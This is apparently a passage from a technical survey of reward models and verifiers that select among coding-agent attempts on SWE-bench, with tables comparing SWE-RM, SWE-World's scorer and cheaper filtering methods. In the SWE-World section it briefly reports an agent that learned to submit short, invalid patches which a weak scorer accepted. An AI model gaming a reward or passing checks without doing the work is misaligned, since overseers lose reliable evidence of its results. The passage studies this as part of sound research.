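According to figures collected in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter agent went from 34.4% to 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts, and DeepSWE's went from 42.2% to 59.0%. Anthropic's "high compute" procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the background section, also combines tests with a scoring model.

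### Training SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues ran agents based on Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 on four public collections of coding tasks. This produced more than 400,000 attempts, of which about 100,000 were usable. They used the fail-to-pass tests to label each one. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests were often too strict or the descriptions too vague. This removes some wrong "unresolved" labels but doesn't catch tests that accept a bad fix.

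They then fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token, to read an attempt and answer YES or NO. The score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Shum and colleagues call this generative classification. But the model writes no evaluation before its answer, so it works like a scalar outcome reward model. Unlike a model trained on preference pairs, it learns from absolute labels, so its scores are comparable between tasks.

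The team tested it on 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues:

| Selector | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | – | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless | Runs tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Gym verifier | Reward model | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, tests only | Runs tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE, scores only | Reward model | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | Reward model | 62.0 | 74.6 |

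With the stronger generator, three of the four older selectors did worse than taking one attempt. SWE-RM also came first, with 48.8%, on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied none of its training data. The next best selector reached 44.6%.

The comparison leaves out DeepSWE's hybrid procedure, which combines tests and scores, so it doesn't show that a good reward model beats that procedure. Shum and colleagues also compared training mixtures on the same 500 issues they used for the final figures, which may make those figures slightly optimistic.

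### Too few examples and too short an input

Whether extra attempts helped depended on the amount of training data. Reward models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better as the number of attempts grew, but with fewer than 5,000 examples, accuracy could fall as attempts were added. Shum and colleagues give the usual explanation for over-optimisation, which is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt that the model scores too highly. Increasing the training data from 25,000 examples to 100,000 improved selection only a little.

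The older verifiers may have done so badly because they were trained on few examples from few repositories. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on 2,636 examples and R2E-Gym's on 3,321, in both cases from about ten repositories. SWE-RM's examples came from about 170 repositories.

Input length mattered just as much. A reward model can't score an attempt that doesn't fit into its input, so the system never selects it:

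| Input limit in tokens | Attempts it can score | Accuracy with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8 |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4 |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6 |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0 |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4 |

These figures appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolved 67.0% of issues with one attempt. If so, SWE-RM would have barely improved on that with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers. The last doubling of the limit admitted only 0.5% more attempts but added 1.4 points, or seven issues, so some of that gain is probably chance.

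Which model generated the training attempts mattered much less. A reward model trained only on Claude's attempts scored 58.2% when selecting among Flash's attempts and 70.6% among Max's. Training on each generator's own attempts gave 58.6% and 71.0%, a difference of two issues in each case. In this test, a selector trained on one company's model worked about equally well on another's, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had suspected that their maths verifier relied on coarse features of one generator's solutions.

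### Two verifiers that selected equally well

Early in the project, Shum and colleagues trained two verifiers that were almost equally good at selection. Selecting with verifier A improved on a single attempt by 4.7 points, and selecting with verifier B improved on it by 4.5. When the team used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

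Best-of-N depends only on which attempt comes first for each issue. The team measured two other properties. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A made-up example with two issues shows how it can differ between equally good selectors:

| | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, successful attempt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
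| Issue 1, failed attempt | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Issue 2, successful attempt | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Issue 2, failed attempt | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both verifiers choose the successful attempt for each issue. But the second verifier scores the failed attempt at issue 1 higher than the successful attempt at issue 2, so it correctly orders only three of the four pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. Its AUC is 0.75, and the first verifier's is 1. The real verifiers' AUCs differed by 0.095.

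The second property is calibration. The team sorted attempts into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its attempts that had succeeded. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. If half of the attempts score 0.9 and 60% of them succeed, while the other half score 0.2 and 20% succeed, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. Verifier A's error was about a third of Verifier B's.

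Calibration can be terrible without affecting selection, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. Shum and colleagues' experiments with the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data come close to this case:

| Successes to failures | Calibration error, Flash | Accuracy, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Accuracy, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0 | 0.121 | 71.0 |
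| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8 | 0.157 | 70.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0 | 0.371 | 69.4 |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6 | 0.299 | 71.8 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2 | 0.541 | 70.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the calibration error more than quadrupled, while accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Flash and 0.4 for Max. Much of the error seems to come from a wrong estimate of how often attempts succeed. With a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training examples were successes, but 67% of Max's attempts succeed, a difference of 0.56 that is very close to the measured error of 0.541. A verifier calibrated on one generator could therefore be poorly calibrated on a better or worse one. The finished SWE-RM, however, had calibration errors of only 0.047 to 0.080 on three generators of very different strength.

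Calibration matters at inference time if a developer wants to hand an issue to a person whenever the highest score is below a threshold such as 0.5.

It's less clear that poor calibration made verifier B fail as a training reward. Each verifier was trained on 20,000 examples, but A's came from several generators and datasets with a ratio of 2:1, while B's came from Claude alone and one dataset with a ratio of 1:4. The reinforcement learning algorithm also compares attempts at the same task, so scores that are uniformly too high or too low should do little harm. Poor separation between good and bad attempts at one task would do more harm, but the team calculated AUC over all tasks at once, and a verifier can raise that figure, like Landesberg's overall correlation, just by recognising easy issues. Rescaling B's scores without changing their order, and then training with them, would show how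 much calibration mattered.

A good reward model helped in training. An agent rewarded with both the test result and SWE-RM's score resolved 54.8% of issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for an agent rewarded with the test result alone.

### SWE-World: a scorer that sees the answer

Sun and colleagues built a scorer that predicts the result of running the tests. It reasons through the code, writes a test report that lists which tests would pass, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The scorer produces three verdicts on each attempt, and the system returns the attempt with the highest average. With eight attempts, this raised their 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the OpenHands verifier, built for an open platform for software agents, reached 59.6%. R2E-Gym's verifier reached 59.4% and stopped improving after about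 five attempts.

Sun and colleagues credit the written report, but their scorer also has much more information than the other two verifiers, which read only the agent's attempt and its patch. Its prompt contains the hidden tests, the reference fix that the project's developers wrote, and an analysis of the bug that another model wrote using that fix. A new bug has no reference fix, so the 68.2% doesn't show how well the scorer would work for someone using an agent on their own code. Where the hidden tests exist and the software runs, running the tests would be more accurate than predicting their results. The method is useful mainly for producing training data from old repositories that no longer build, which was Sun and colleagues' main aim.

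Having the scorer write out its reasoning does seem to help when the information is the same. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples, the scorer was right 71.2% of the time with written reasoning and 57.8% without it. When the team used the version without reasoning as a training reward, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the scorer accepted.

Training the scorer for this task improved accuracy very little. The 72-billion-parameter version was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for GLM-4.7, a general model that Sun and colleagues only prompted. Both were wrong about almost a quarter of attempts, even though the prompt included the correct fix.

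### The distance to Pass@K

Ordinary verifiers leave most of the possible gain unused. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, sampled 32 attempts per issue from three agents and tried four open verifiers on them, including R2E-Gym's and the OpenHands one. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, used SWE-World's scorer on eight attempts by a stronger agent. The last column gives recovery, Landesberg's measure of the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves:

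| Agent | Selector | One attempt | Selected | Pass@K | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | Best of four verifiers | 50.0 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 30% |
| SWE-Hero-14B | Best of four verifiers | 57.4 | 62.6 | 78.4 | 25% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | Best of four verifiers | 60.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | 23% |
| SWE-Master-32B | SWE-World's scorer | 61.4 | 70.8 | 76.2 | 64% |

Even these figures for the first three agents are generous, because they use whichever verifier did best for each agent. A larger verifier didn't help. The SWE-Lego project's 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter verifiers differed by at most 0.6 points on any of the three agents.

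SWE-RM probably recovers more. Its 7.6-point gain for Qwen3-Coder-Max would be a 23% recovery if Pass@32 were 100%, and the real Pass@32 must be lower, which makes the recovery higher. But the generators differ, and none of these papers reports results for SWE-RM on Ludwig and colleagues' attempts.

An agent is unlikely to write a working patch by luck, so Pass@K is a more realistic ceiling here than on multiple-choice questions. It is still inexact because some patches pass incomplete tests without fixing the bug, and a selector loses points for correctly rejecting them.

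### Cheaper ways to filter attempts

Scoring long attempts is expensive. Han and colleagues measured the hybrid procedure on 16 attempts by DeepSWE's agent. The reward model processed about 850,000 tokens per issue, roughly as many as the agent had used to produce the attempts, and writing the extra tests brought the total for verification to about 1,050,000. (Reading a token costs less than writing one, so verification's share of the actual bill is probably smaller.)

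Their method, LatentSift, replaces the first round of scoring. It uses the hidden states that the agent's own model computed while it was working, so no second model has to read the log:

1. Before deployment, collect hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at other repositories' issues. Keep separate sets for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received.
2. For each step of a new attempt, find the nearest stored state from a successful attempt and the nearest from a failed one. The step's margin is the distance to the failed state minus the distance to the successful one.
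3. Average the margins over the attempt, giving later steps more weight, and rank the attempts separately on reasoning, commands and output. An attempt's distance score is its worst rank of the three.
4. Average this with the rank from a small linear model trained on the same stored attempts, and keep the top half.

If a step is 4 away from the nearest successful state and 6 away from the nearest failed one, its margin is +2, which counts in the attempt's favour. The usual tests and reward model then choose among the remaining half of the attempts.

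On DeepSWE's agent, this cut verification tokens by 62%, and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.1%. On R2E-Gym's agent, it halved verification tokens, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 47.7%. Replacing R2E-Gym's verifier with DeepSWE's raised accuracy further, to 49.7%, but saved no tokens.

Discarding half of the attempts without losing every successful one is easy, however. Among issues with at least one successful attempt in the 16, LatentSift kept a successful one 97.7% of the time and the reward model 97.4%, but choosing half at random also did so 93.2% of the time. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps, which requires no hidden states, gave practically the same final accuracy as LatentSift for R2E-Gym's agent (47.6%) but was 1.7 points worse for DeepSWE's. LatentSift also needs a new set of stored attempts for each agent and access to the agent's hidden states, so a developer who uses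 an agent through a company's interface can't apply it.

Judging attempts before they are finished also saves computation. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, compares several possible actions at each step with a process reward model and drops the weak ones before the agent uses more tokens on them.

### Results beyond SWE-bench Verified

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February that the benchmark was no longer useful, because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A reward model may recognise a fix from its training data, which would make it look better at selection than it would be on new code. And when a test rejects a correct patch, the selector that chose it gets no credit.

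All the selection results so far in this section come from those 500 issues, which cover only 12 Python repositories. Shum and colleagues used newer benchmarks only to test agents trained with SWE-RM, and those agents made one attempt at each task.

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports selection results on two other benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder issues, and SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Its selector follows Agentless and uses tests instead of a reward model. The paper mainly aims to produce better attempts for the same money. Its system sometimes returns to a step in the middle of an earlier attempt and continues differently from there, instead of starting from scratch. It favors steps where the agent looked at rarely visited files and reasoned at length.

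Ding and Zhang compare this method with ten fresh attempts by Devstral-Small-2, a small open model, using the same selector and number of attempts for both. The method hardly changed the result on SWE-Bench Pro (from 28.7% to 29.0%) but raised it from 31.0% to 38.0% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, at 9% lower cost. Because the selector was the same, the gain came from better candidates. The results don't show how much selection itself added on either benchmark, because the comparison doesn't include a single attempt.

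They also tried having a prompted judge pick the step to return to. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 54% when the judge picked the step, 56% when the step was random, and 60% with their own rule. The gap between the judge and random steps is only one issue, but the judge cost $1.87 per issue, more than the agent itself ($1.44).
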